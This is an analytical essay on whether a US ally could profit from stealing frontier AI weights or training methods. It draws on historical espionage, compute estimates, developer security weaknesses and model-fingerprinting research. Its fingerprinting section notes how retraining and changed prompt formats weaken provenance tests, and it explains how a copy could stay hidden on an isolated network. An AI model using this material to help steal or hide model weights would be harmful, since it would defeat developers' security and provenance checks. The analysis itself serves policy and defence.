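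Open models are still unreliable against difficult targets. Epoch could not repeat its Firefox result on Chrome. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A service that mostly attacks poorly defended networks would gain little from a stolen model, but one that has to get into another government's best-protected systems might gain a great deal. Even if the advantage lasted only a few months, the service could keep its access to those systems afterwards.

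An ally that fears another cut-off like the one in June 2026 has less reason to steal a model than it might seem, because open models, like a stolen copy, would keep working whatever Washington decided. AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, since the provider cannot change or withdraw them. During a cut-off, the stolen copy's only advantage would be its lead of a few months over open models, which would probably overtake it before a year-long cut-off ended.

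All this assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models, which they may not. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban might not stop Chinese companies, but Beijing could decide that China's best models were too useful to give away, or the companies could choose to charge for them. Allies could still use the weights they had already downloaded, but they would get no better ones, and a copied frontier model could then stay ahead of the lawful alternatives for years. American allies that rely on open models as insurance are mostly relying on a few Chinese companies.

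### Why engines and chips are different

The technology that French and Israeli services took in the 1980s kept its value much longer. An air force may fly the same type of jet engine for 30 or 40 years, so a rival that stole the drawings could spend a decade learning to cast the turbine blades and still have a useful engine. Chip designs age faster, but they also need a factory. Toner says a stolen AI chip design is of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced plants, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

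A stolen model can be used without a factory as soon as it is loaded onto suitable computers, but it may be out of date within months. Its weights would therefore be most attractive to a government with an urgent need, such as a war or a negotiation that will be over in three months. They would be of little use to a government that wants to build up an industry, as France was trying to do for Bull, and the methods behind the model would be worth more to it.

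The difference also affects how long a service can wait for a safer opportunity. A year's delay matters little when the target is an engine design, but after a year the service will no longer have any reason to steal a particular model.

### If the model can do AI research

All of this treats the model as a tool that slowly becomes obsolete. But if it could speed up AI research, an ally might use it to build a better one, and a four-month lead might never close. Toner told the Senate that many AI researchers and chief executives believe such a feedback loop is possible.

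Whether the lead lasts depends on how quickly the ally extends it. Suppose the ally gains another k months on the open-weight developers in each month that it holds the lead. It gains 4k months during the first four months, 4k² more during those 4k months, and so on. If k is below 1, the lead lasts 4 ÷ (1 − k) months in total, which is a little over five months when k is 0.25 and eight when k is 0.5. The lead lasts indefinitely only if k is 1 or more.

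For most allies k is probably small. They would be competing with Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon, which have experienced researchers and their own models. They would also need chips for experiments, and according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. If an ally's researchers would be slower than Moonshot's without the stolen model, the model might only help them keep pace.

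An ally would have even less chance of catching the company it stole from, which would have the same model, far more chips and a successor already in training. Aschenbrenner's worry about the American lead therefore applies more to China than to any ally.

Frontier progress may be speeding up. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Epoch's trend predicted, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point and do not attribute it to AI doing research. Faster progress would make a lead of the same length more valuable. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is worth a little under five points on Epoch's index. At twice that pace it would be worth more than nine, a difference that might matter a good deal to an army.

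A copied model is most likely to give an ally a lasting lead if American developers stop releasing their strongest research models. Open developers could not distil models they had no access to, so they might fall further behind each year, while an ally with a copy would not. The ally would still need a competent developer of its own and enough chips to test the model's ideas.

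## Whether an ally could run a copied model and build on it

An ally could run a copied frontier model for its intelligence service on a few dozen servers. Building a better model from it would take a training laboratory, and few allies have one close to the American frontier. Earlier industrial spies rarely had this choice between using and building, because a stolen design, such as a drawing of a jet engine, is useful only to someone who can manufacture the product.

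### Why stolen drawings do not make a fighter

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2018) that a country can no longer catch up by stealing designs. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 with China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters. They found that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, despite globalisation and hacking.

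A copier needs factories and suppliers nearly as good as the original maker's, and it needs tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and do not write down. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) gives examples. A weapon can fail because of impurities in a turbine blade, or because someone rinsed a new weld in water with too much chloroform in it. A perfect part can corrode early because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs often leave out such details and may be out of date. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

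Chinese engines have since gone into service on China's stealth fighter, so the lack of tacit knowledge caused a long delay rather than a permanent failure. That fits with Gilli and Gilli (2019), who expected in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that China would need long and expensive trial and error.

None of this would stop a thief who had a model's weights. The weights are the finished product, and the skill of the people who trained the model has already gone into them. Stealing them is more like taking an aircraft that the thief can copy at will than like taking its drawings.

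The argument applies much better to algorithmic insights. A developer writes its training code for its own computers and data, and the code does not record all the failed experiments that led to it. An engineer who obtained the code might not know which settings matter. But in some ways, copied work is easier to build on in AI than in aviation. A laboratory can test many training methods on a small model in days, without manufacturing any parts. It can also ask a capable model to explain the stolen code, which may make up for some of the experience it lacks.

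### What spying did for East Germany

The Gillis studied particular weapons, while *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured the effect of spying on a whole economy. It used a database in which the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged the technical material its informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989.

An earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes the method. The Stasi had attached keywords to each item, which the two economists used to assign about 150,000 items to 16 industries. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity (the output that its workers and machines do not account for) in West and East Germany. If spying worked, the productivity gap between West and East should have narrowed most in the industries that had received the most secrets over the previous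 three years.

It did, but the Stasi might have sent its spies to industries where the gap was about to change anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked at cases where a productive informant suddenly went silent, probably because of something like retirement or a lost job. Using these cases, they estimated a larger but less certain effect. They also tested whether the Stasi's secrets appeared to help 18 Western countries that never received them, and found no such pattern overall.

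The published study estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to the West would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same effect as a gain of about 15 per cent and puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year. The costs were small by comparison. The last head of East German foreign intelligence told a parliamentary committee that his service's yearly operating budget was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks.

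Most of the benefit came from a few good items. The Stasi's evaluators gave their top grade to only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed, and those had by far the largest effect. Some items with low grades also seemed to help, so the evaluators sometimes misjudged. When they graded an item after it arrived, they typically took about four months. If an allied service sorted stolen training methods at that speed, some would be worthless by the time it finished.

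Spying also helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. In the 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the effect was about 12 times as large where the gap was smallest as where it was widest, and they could not distinguish the effect at the widest gaps from zero. Engineers have to understand most of a technology before they can learn the rest from a stolen document. If the same is true of AI, an ally with an experienced developer would gain far more from a stolen training method than an ally that had never trained a large model.

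Electronics may be the closest parallel to AI, because it moved fast and the Stasi considered it vital. About two-thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics, at least in part, yet East Germany still fell further behind. According to the draft, West German productivity in the industry was 376 per cent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989, and without spying the gap would have reached 562 per cent. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

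Spying may even have made East Germany less likely to take the lead in technology. Its industries that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that they did less research of their own. Gudrais's *The Seductions of Snooping* reports that Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, concluded that its technical spying was mostly futile as a way to overtake the West. A government that fed its national AI developer stolen methods would run the same risk.

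An ally would probably gain less than East Germany did, because East Germany was under a Western trade embargo and stole things that an ally can buy, license or learn by hiring people. The Stasi collected documents and samples, so the study is much more informative about stealing algorithmic insights than about stealing weights, which can be used without a factory having to reproduce them.

### The computers needed to run a copy

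American developers generally do not publish the size of their best models, so this section uses the largest open-weight models as a guide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. If each is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the file is 1.4 terabytes.

That is small enough for one server. Nvidia's B300 processor has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server has eight of them, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes. The copy would leave about 0.9 terabytes free for the documents and conversations the model is working on. A model three times as large would need at least two servers.

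One server would be enough for a small team, but the number a whole organisation would need depends on how many AI agents it runs at once. If a server produces 5,000 tokens a second in total, and an agent working on a task by itself uses 50 a second, the server can run 100 agents at once. It draws about 14 kilowatts, not counting cooling.

| User | Agents at once | Servers | Processors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
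| Intelligence service: 5,000 staff with one agent each | 5,000 | 50 | 400 | 0.7 megawatts |
| Ministry: 100,000 staff, of whom one in ten is using an agent | 10,000 | 100 | 800 | 1.4 megawatts |
| Economy: 30 million workers, of whom one in ten is using an agent | 3 million | 30,000 | 240,000 | 420 megawatts |

The speed of 5,000 tokens a second is an assumption, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. But the first two rows are so small that they would remain affordable even if the error were large. A server costs roughly half a million dollars, so even Estonia could afford one or two. The intelligence service would pay about $25 million, which is near the bottom of the range that Woodward and Rogoyski give for running models for sensitive government work.

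Some allies already have large enough computers. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 older Nvidia processors. If each does a quarter of the work of a B300, the machine equals about 1,360 B300s, enough for both the intelligence service and the ministry. Jupiter, a German supercomputer at Jülich, has about 24,000 similar processors and could serve both five times over. An intelligence service would be unlikely to put a secret copy on a machine it shares with university scientists, but these machines show that governments can buy and run computers on this scale.

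Jupiter could meet only about one-fortieth of the whole economy's needs. The large centres that the EU plans under InvestAI would have about 100,000 processors each, so a country with 30 million workers would need nearly two and a half of them. All four or five centres would cover 50 to 60 million of the EU's roughly 200 million workers. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe had only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 75 per cent for the United States.

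A stolen copy could therefore give an intelligence service its own frontier model, but its country would still have to rent American ones. The government would also have trouble offering the copy to the public, since wide use would make the theft easier to discover.

Besides the file, the service would need software that fits the model's architecture, which its engineers would have to write or adapt. They might also have to convert the weights if the developer had prepared them for a different kind of chip. And they would have to replace the surrounding programs, called scaffolding or harnesses, that let an agent use tools and check its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count these programs among the insights that improve what a model can do. At first, the copy might perform worse than the original does for a paying customer. Good open-source substitutes exist for much of this software,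 so a competent team would probably need weeks or months.

### Running a model and improving it

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares a country's position in AI to its air power. A country can buy modern fighter jets, but if it cannot design and build them, it will always rely on a foreign partner. An ally with a copied model would be in a weaker position than a country that buys jets, because it would have no supplier to provide support or the next version.

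It could still adapt the model it had. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new material, might teach it a neglected dialect or the format of a service's reports. Standard methods for adjusting every weight need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for a model of Kimi K3's size. Holding that much would take about 20 of the servers in the first row of the table, and training would need some working memory on top of that. Other methods adjust only a small share of the weights and need far less memory.

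Training a successor is much harder. A single frontier training cluster draws at least 125 megawatts, about 180 times as much as the intelligence service's 50 servers. The ally would also lack most of what the developer used to produce the weights:

- **Training code.** Weights can reveal some of the developer's innovations, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. They probably reveal the model's design better than the process that produced it, such as the order in which the developer introduced its data or the settings it tried and abandoned.
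- **Data.** The developer's collections do not come with the file. But the copy could write training material for its successor, and the ally would not face the account limits and refusals that hamper distillation from outside. Weights therefore make up for missing data better than for missing code.
- **Staff.** Negele and colleagues report that Europe loses much of its best AI talent to richer American companies. People who have run large training projects know how to notice that one is going wrong and what to do about it, and a stolen file would not teach an ally's engineers that.

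Allies can lawfully address the shortage of staff by hiring. Many of the experts they lack are citizens of allied countries, and a developer in Paris or Toronto can offer them a job. Britain got much of its atomic bomb design from its own scientists who returned from Los Alamos. A returning researcher may still have to keep the former employer's secrets, but will still know how to debug a training run.

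### When insights are the better target

A state with its own developer would usually gain more from insights than from weights, because it could use the insights in every later model. The figures on progress in a July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the damage from a particular theft, though the study does not try to measure this itself.

Better methods have been equivalent to roughly tripling computing power each year. In 2025 Mistral, the leading French developer, announced its first data centre, with 18,000 processors. If Mistral stole a year's worth of methods that it did not already have, the gain would be equivalent to adding 36,000 processors. For a state laboratory with 500 processors, the same theft would be equivalent to adding only 1,000, which would still leave it with far too little computing power to train a frontier model.

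Even a perfect theft would not close the gap in hardware. The computing that developers use to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and with better methods included, effective computing has grown about 15-fold a year. By Negele and colleagues' figures, the United States has about 15 times as much AI computing capacity as Europe. If European developers knew every American method but had one-fifteenth of the computing for each training run, they would be a year behind.

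That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Negele and colleagues estimated that European models were only six to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones in 2025, without any known theft. A developer can concentrate its processors on one important run and learn from published research. The calculation still suggests that stolen methods would help Europe follow the frontier more closely but would not be enough for Europe to lead.

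The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that good methods can partly compensate for a lack of computers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, two of its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The company reported spending $5.6 million on one model's final training run, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. An ally that stole such methods might skip many of the experiments, but it would still need its own engineers and computers to make them work.

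Some insights take far fewer resources to use. A small team can apply methods for refining a finished model or running it with less computation, and these methods can improve an open-weight model that anyone can download. A method that halved the computation needed to run a model would cut the economy's requirement in the table from 240,000 processors to 120,000. Such methods may be the most useful things to take for an ally with good engineers but no large training cluster.

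An ally with no developer has little use for insights, though it could trade them to a country that has one. It would do better to take weights, if it took anything. It could also wait. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) points out that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a frontier developer has demonstrated it.

### Who could receive the material

A service that steals for industry needs a company that knows what to ask for. Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics firm, worked so closely with the Stasi that the Stasi opened a branch office there. In November 1986 the firm's director requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi's informants delivered useful material in May and June 1988, about 18 months later. A chip maker could still learn from the material after that delay, but an AI developer that waited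 18 months for a training method would probably have already read about the method or worked it out.

Mistral is the most obvious candidate in an allied country to run a copied model and build on it. It trains its own large models and already supplies the French armed forces, and French intelligence has helped a national computer company before. Canada's Cohere also trains its own models, but it sells mainly to businesses and depends heavily on the American market. Nvidia has invested in both companies. Their managers would have to weigh the benefit of a stolen method against the risk of losing access to American money, customers and chips.

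Japan has several developers, including Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. South Korea has run a state-backed contest to build a national model, with entrants such as LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Both countries have the engineers and the industrial base to use stolen insights. Their governments would have to decide which developer to favour, and the others would have good reason to complain if they found out.

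Israel's AI21 Labs is small by comparison, but the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has reportedly built its own language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit could therefore almost certainly run a copied model without any company's help. Britain's strongest laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so British intelligence would have no domestic developer of similar quality to give insights to.

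Among the partners, Abu Dhabi has the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has HUMAIN. Their governments control them, so an intelligence service could pass material to them more easily than to a private company, much as the Stasi passed material to Zeiss. Both have plenty of money, but they rely on American chips that Washington could refuse to license.

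Giving stolen material to any developer is riskier than keeping it inside an intelligence service. A few dozen cleared engineers could run a copied model on an isolated network, and the officers who used it would not need to know where it came from. If the theft became known, the government could say it had acted for national security, which would be much harder to claim if it had given a stolen method to a company with products to sell.

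A company also has more people who might talk. Its researchers have friends at American developers and may later work there themselves. The researchers would want to know why a new method worked so well when nobody had shown them the experiments behind it. Knowingly receiving stolen trade secrets is a crime under American law, so the company's managers could be prosecuted and lose their American customers.

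A developer therefore has the most to lose by accepting stolen insights, though it could also make the most use of them. An intelligence service takes less risk, but it can do little with insights without a developer, and the weights it can use go out of date within months. A defence contractor or a state laboratory might avoid some of these problems, since its staff already work under secrecy rules. It would still need enough processors to train a large model, and hardly any allied government has given a secret laboratory that many.

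## Whether the theft would be discovered

A theft can be discovered while it is happening, when outsiders examine what the ally has made with the copy, or years later, when someone talks or an American agency intercepts a message that reveals it. Dean guessed that Washington would learn of a Chinese theft of weights within a month. An ally would have to avoid detection for that month and then keep the theft secret for decades, because disclosure would still be damaging long after the copy had lost its value.

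### While the theft is under way

In Dean's example, the weights take up 2 terabytes, equivalent to about a billion pages of typed text, while the important secrets take up a kilobyte, or half a page. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make copying them easier to monitor or prevent. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model questions and read its answers, so hardly anyone has a good reason to move the whole file. A developer can keep the weights behind an interface that permits ordinary uses, and treat any other attempted use as a possible theft. It can also limit how much data leaves the data centre, which Dean considers the main challenge in reaching the third of RAND's five security levels. But it cannot disconnect the machines completely, because customers have to reach the model.

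These precautions don't protect a training method that an engineer can remember. To catch that kind of theft, a developer has to watch people. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security is an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, and that the company keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. In its stock-market filing, the company said people had already sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try.

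Such measures can work, and OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room. A patient source who takes only what they legitimately know is much harder to spot. Dean assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the people with access to a leading American company's secrets were leaking to China, a rate he considered roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project's. In his forecast, one of them stays in place until August 2027, well after the company has begun restricting access.

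The NSA says it is helping the developers defend themselves, according to Lotz, but it has not explained how. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, while the companies still handle their own security. The NSA may therefore know much more about what a new model can do than about who has been inside the developer's network.

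The developers' defences are probably too weak to stop a capable state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews had put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) summarises the same report as placing them below it. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups, but stopping a standard operation by a leading intelligence service requires the next level up.

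Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, so they may be too harsh. But in its August risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could yet defend against them.

RAND's levels describe how well a developer can prevent a theft. A developer that fails to prevent one may still discover it later from its records, but nobody has published figures on how often that happens. Discovery is presumably much more likely when the thief copies a billion pages than when the thief copies half a page.

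### How fingerprinting works

Even if nobody notices the theft, the copy can be evidence of it. Model fingerprinting tests whether one model derives from another. Developers begin training with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they learned from the same data. Training a stolen model further usually changes its weights only a little, so they remain similar to the original's.

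The most direct test compares the two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) matches each internal unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other. The units pair up in nearly the same order if the models are related and in random order if they are not, so the test gives the probability that a match is a coincidence. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) instead runs both models on the same 200 inputs and compares how their internal states change from layer to layer.

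Other tests need only the suspect model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the original model gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way. It then asks the suspect model those 40, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often the suspect model makes the same mistake. In one example, a model derived from the original agreed with it on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model agreed on 10. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) has both models continue random scraps of text and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do.

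*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can test whether a suspect model derives from its own. The test uses the order in which the developer's model saw its training data, which only the developer is likely to know. Models retain recent training data better than older data. If the developer shuffled its data at random and the suspect model retains the later parts best, the suspect almost certainly descends from that training run.

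| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect model | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 21 | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Tang and colleagues | Internal states | 56 | Found all 98 related pairs and cleared all 672 unrelated ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written answers | 56 | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false alarms |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Next words | More than 600 | Found 80–90% of derived models; 90–95% of its matches were right |
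| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities of next words | More than 40 derived models | Very strong evidence in all but six cases |

Further training weakens some of these tests more than others. Zhu and colleagues still recognised a model after another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what the original had received. Nikolić and colleagues warn that their test may miss the relationship after heavy retraining on large and varied data. A change in prompt format can matter as much. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the Nikolić test detected 81.6 per cent of related pairs when both models expected the same prompt format, but only 19.4 per cent when the formats differed.

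Most of the tested models were also small. The largest in Zhang's and Tang's collections had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. A larger model probably contains more evidence of its origin, but this has not yet been shown for frontier models. Nikolić's and Zhang's groups also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test, but an intelligence service might well try. Zhu's and Tang's groups did test their methods against deliberate disguises, and the methods still worked, but the groups had only tried disguises they thought of themselves.

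### False matches

An accused ally could reply that its model resembles an American one because both were trained on the same internet data, which is a reasonable defence against some tests. Tang and colleagues tried three earlier methods on their 672 pairs of unrelated models. One method wrongly linked every pair, and the other two linked about 98 and 71 per cent. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that two independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant.

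When a developer tests many models, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose it uses Zhang's method on 500 foreign models, one of which is stolen. It should expect about five false matches and has an 88 per cent chance of catching the real copy. Any given match then has only about a 15 per cent chance of being the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should make an accusation based on their test alone.

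The original developer can do much better if it has kept its records. In all but six of Kuditipudi's cases, the probability of such a strong match occurring by chance was about one in 100 million or less. At that rate, testing 500 models would almost never produce a false match. The developer would still have to persuade others that the match was real, and it might not want to show them its training data.

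A negative result would not completely clear an ally. Zhu's test classifies a model trained on another model's outputs as independent, because the two models' weights started as different random numbers. The test can show that an ally is running someone else's model under a new name, but not where the ally's training data came from.

### Commercial products and secret networks

These tests are useful only if an outsider can access the copy. If an allied company sold access to it, the American developer could buy a subscription and ask it the questions. Zhang and colleagues needed only 38 seconds to check a small model. If the company published the weights, the developer could use the stronger tests as well.

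Researchers check published models for copying even when no wronged developer asks them to. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared simple statistics of the weights in open models and alleged that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. The comparison was possible because both companies had published their weights. With a closed American model, only the developer has the original, but it could prove its case without revealing the weights by giving an independent laboratory Tang's fingerprint, which takes up less than a third of a megabyte.

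A copy inside an intelligence service would be harder to detect, because nobody outside could send it a question. The 50 or so servers needed for 5,000 staff would be an ordinary purchase for a government. Mostly text would leave the building, but text can sometimes identify the model that wrote it. In one version of Kuditipudi's test, a few hundred tokens were enough, but the developer first had to repeat the last part of its training, perhaps 1 per cent, several times with the data in a different order. For a training run that cost $1 billion, each repeat would cost about $10 million. A developer would spend that only if it already strongly suspected a theft.

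A government document written with a stolen model would often not prove the theft. If the developer also sells access to the model, an official could have written the document with an ordinary subscription. Text from a model that the developer has never released would be much stronger evidence, and unreleased models are also the most valuable to steal.

The theft becomes harder to keep secret if the service shares its copy with ministries or contractors, since any of them could leak the file. A leaked model's weights can show which model it was derived from. RAND's short list of leaked models includes one from Mistral, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the leaked weights that it derived from Meta's Llama 2. Mistral could explain the match because Meta had published Llama 2 for others to build on, but an ally with a stolen model could not give that explanation.

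A computer maker with a rival's stolen documents could say that its own engineers had solved the same problem, and sometimes they might have. Stolen training methods can be explained away similarly, since competing laboratories often discover the same methods within weeks. A copied model is far better evidence of theft than a copied computer was, because two laboratories do not arrive at the same trillions of weights by accident. But a computer maker had to sell its machines to benefit from the theft, while an intelligence service can get everything it wants from a copied model without showing it to anyone.

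### Spying on a country that spies on its allies

The US government might also learn of the theft without examining the copy. The NSA runs the world's largest signals-intelligence system, which it has used against allied governments. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported that American intelligence had targeted German chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. In 2015 WikiLeaks published what appeared to be NSA summaries of conversations involving three successive French presidents. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used its partnership with Danish military intelligence to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway.

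President Obama promised in January 2014 that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a "compelling national security purpose". The theft of a frontier model would easily meet that standard. The promise also did not cover the officials and intelligence chiefs who would run such an operation.

American agencies also recruit people in allied services. In 2014 German police arrested a clerk at the country's foreign intelligence service who had sold about 200 documents to the CIA. The Americans could discover a theft by one of their closest allies even without recruiting anyone, because they share networks and staff with those allies. Edward Snowden, an American contractor working in Hawaii, took tens of thousands of documents belonging to GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. A British service that stole an American model would have to hide the operation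 from American colleagues who work in the same buildings and use the same systems. France shares less with the United States, so its services would find it easier to hide a theft.

The NSA doesn't see everything. A service that expects American surveillance can limit an operation to a few people who never discuss it by telephone, and ministers may not mention it in their conversations. The public cases also involve surveillance of political leaders, which is easier than getting inside a well-guarded intelligence operation. China's services also have to worry about American interception, but unlike allied services, they don't have American liaison officers working in their buildings.

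Encrypted messages that are secure today may become readable later. Faisal notes that the NSA believes adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption, and the NSA could store allied messages for the same reason. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that with enough computing power they could plausibly break some of the encryption now in use. Newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. An ally that has not yet adopted them could be exposed by its old messages, as Soviet intelligence was in the 1940s when cables it had sent years earlier identified Klaus Fuchs.

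People are the other long-term danger. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a one in a thousand chance of giving it away in any year, whether by talking, defecting or confessing. The rate is invented, but the effect of numbers and time is not:

| People who know | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

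The few dozen engineers running a copy on an isolated network would be near the middle row, and a national AI developer would probably be closer to the bottom.

The US government may also discover the theft and say nothing, to protect its source. An ally that hears no complaint therefore cannot conclude that the theft went undetected.

### What would probably stay hidden

The following are judgements, since there are no cases to count:

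| Use of the stolen material | Who could expose it | Would Washington find out? | Would the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods in a state laboratory | Its staff | Possibly | Probably not |
| Training methods in a commercial developer | Current and former staff | Possibly | Possibly |
| Weights on an intelligence service's isolated network | The developer's security staff, the NSA, a few engineers | Possibly | Probably not |
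| Weights shared across ministries | Also thousands of officials and contractors | Probably | Possibly |
| Weights in a commercial product | Also any customer, including the victim | Almost certainly | Probably |

An ally would therefore have the best chance of keeping the theft secret if it used a stolen model only on a small scale inside one service, or if it stole a training method, which leaves no fingerprint.

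A developer that discovers a theft may still not know who did it. American agencies have been fairly cautious about assigning blame even when they had plenty of evidence. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that names six companies and describes millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. On the Chinese state's role, it says only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

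Investigators of a single, careful theft would have less evidence, and they would probably suspect China first. If they initially thought China was ten times as likely as a particular ally to be responsible, they would need evidence that fitted the ally ten times better to consider the two equally likely.

This doubt lowers D, the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality, because an ally suffers little from a theft that Washington blames on someone else. If the developer or the government has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the theft, and then a 50 per cent chance of identifying the ally, D falls from 0.6 to 0.3. For an operation with a one in four chance of success, the model then has to be worth only 1.2 times the damage of being caught, instead of 2.4 times.

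The true reduction is probably smaller. A government can decide how far to trust an ally based on a strong suspicion, without the proof a court would want. Intercepted messages would be enough to create that suspicion, even if no prosecutor could use them. Doubt therefore protects an ally better from a public accusation than from a private one.

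## What discovery would cost the ally

When the United States has caught allies spying on it, it has punished the spies much more heavily than their governments. Jonathan Pollard, the navy analyst who gave Israel military secrets, spent 30 years in prison, while Israel lost part of its intelligence cooperation with Washington for about a month. An ally that expected similar treatment for stealing a model would have little reason to fear being caught. But Washington can take more away from its allies now than it could in the 1980s, and it might regard the theft of a frontier model as more serious than most earlier spying.

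### What exposure has cost before

The FBI arrested Pollard outside the Israeli embassy in November 1985. A month later, the two countries had resumed the cooperation they had partly suspended, according to *Pollard probe ends; U.S., Israel on verge of patching up relations* (Polakoff, 1985). Israel had handed back documents and closed four science bureaus in the United States that had come under suspicion. The State Department said it was satisfied with Israel's "full cooperation".

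Israel had concealed the role of Aviem Sella, the air force officer who recruited Pollard. In March 1987, as a grand jury charged Sella with espionage, Israel gave him command of an air base. American officials refused all contact with him or the base, and he resigned within weeks. Even then, The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy strains US-Israeli ties* reported that congressional sources thought Congress was unlikely to cut Israel's $3 billion in yearly aid, but they expected the State Department and the White House to be less willing to intercede for Israel in later investigations.

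Some of the cost to Israel was never officially announced. In oral histories of American diplomats published by the association ADST (2016), Roger Harrison of the embassy in Tel Aviv recalls a plan to raise Israel's aid automatically with inflation, which the Pollard affair ended. He thought the plan would probably have doubled the aid in 15 years. Even at 3 per cent inflation, close to the actual American rate, Israel would have received about $12 billion more over that period. Congress might have rejected the plan anyway. Still, Samuel Lewis, a former ambassador, thought the Israelis had "risked far more than they could ever benefit from it".

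The distrust also outlasted the suspension. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 1998 CIA director George Tenet threatened to resign if President Clinton released Pollard. It also reports that American cooperation with Israel had limits other allies might not have faced.

France and the United States got over their quarrels of the 1990s more easily. After the French target list leaked in 1993, Hughes Aircraft pulled out of the Paris air show, but Washington is not known to have imposed any sanction. In February 1995 France asked the United States to withdraw five people it accused of spying. The news broke during a French presidential campaign, and many suspected the interior minister of using it to distract from a domestic scandal. By December France was moving back towards NATO's military structures, which it had left in 1966.

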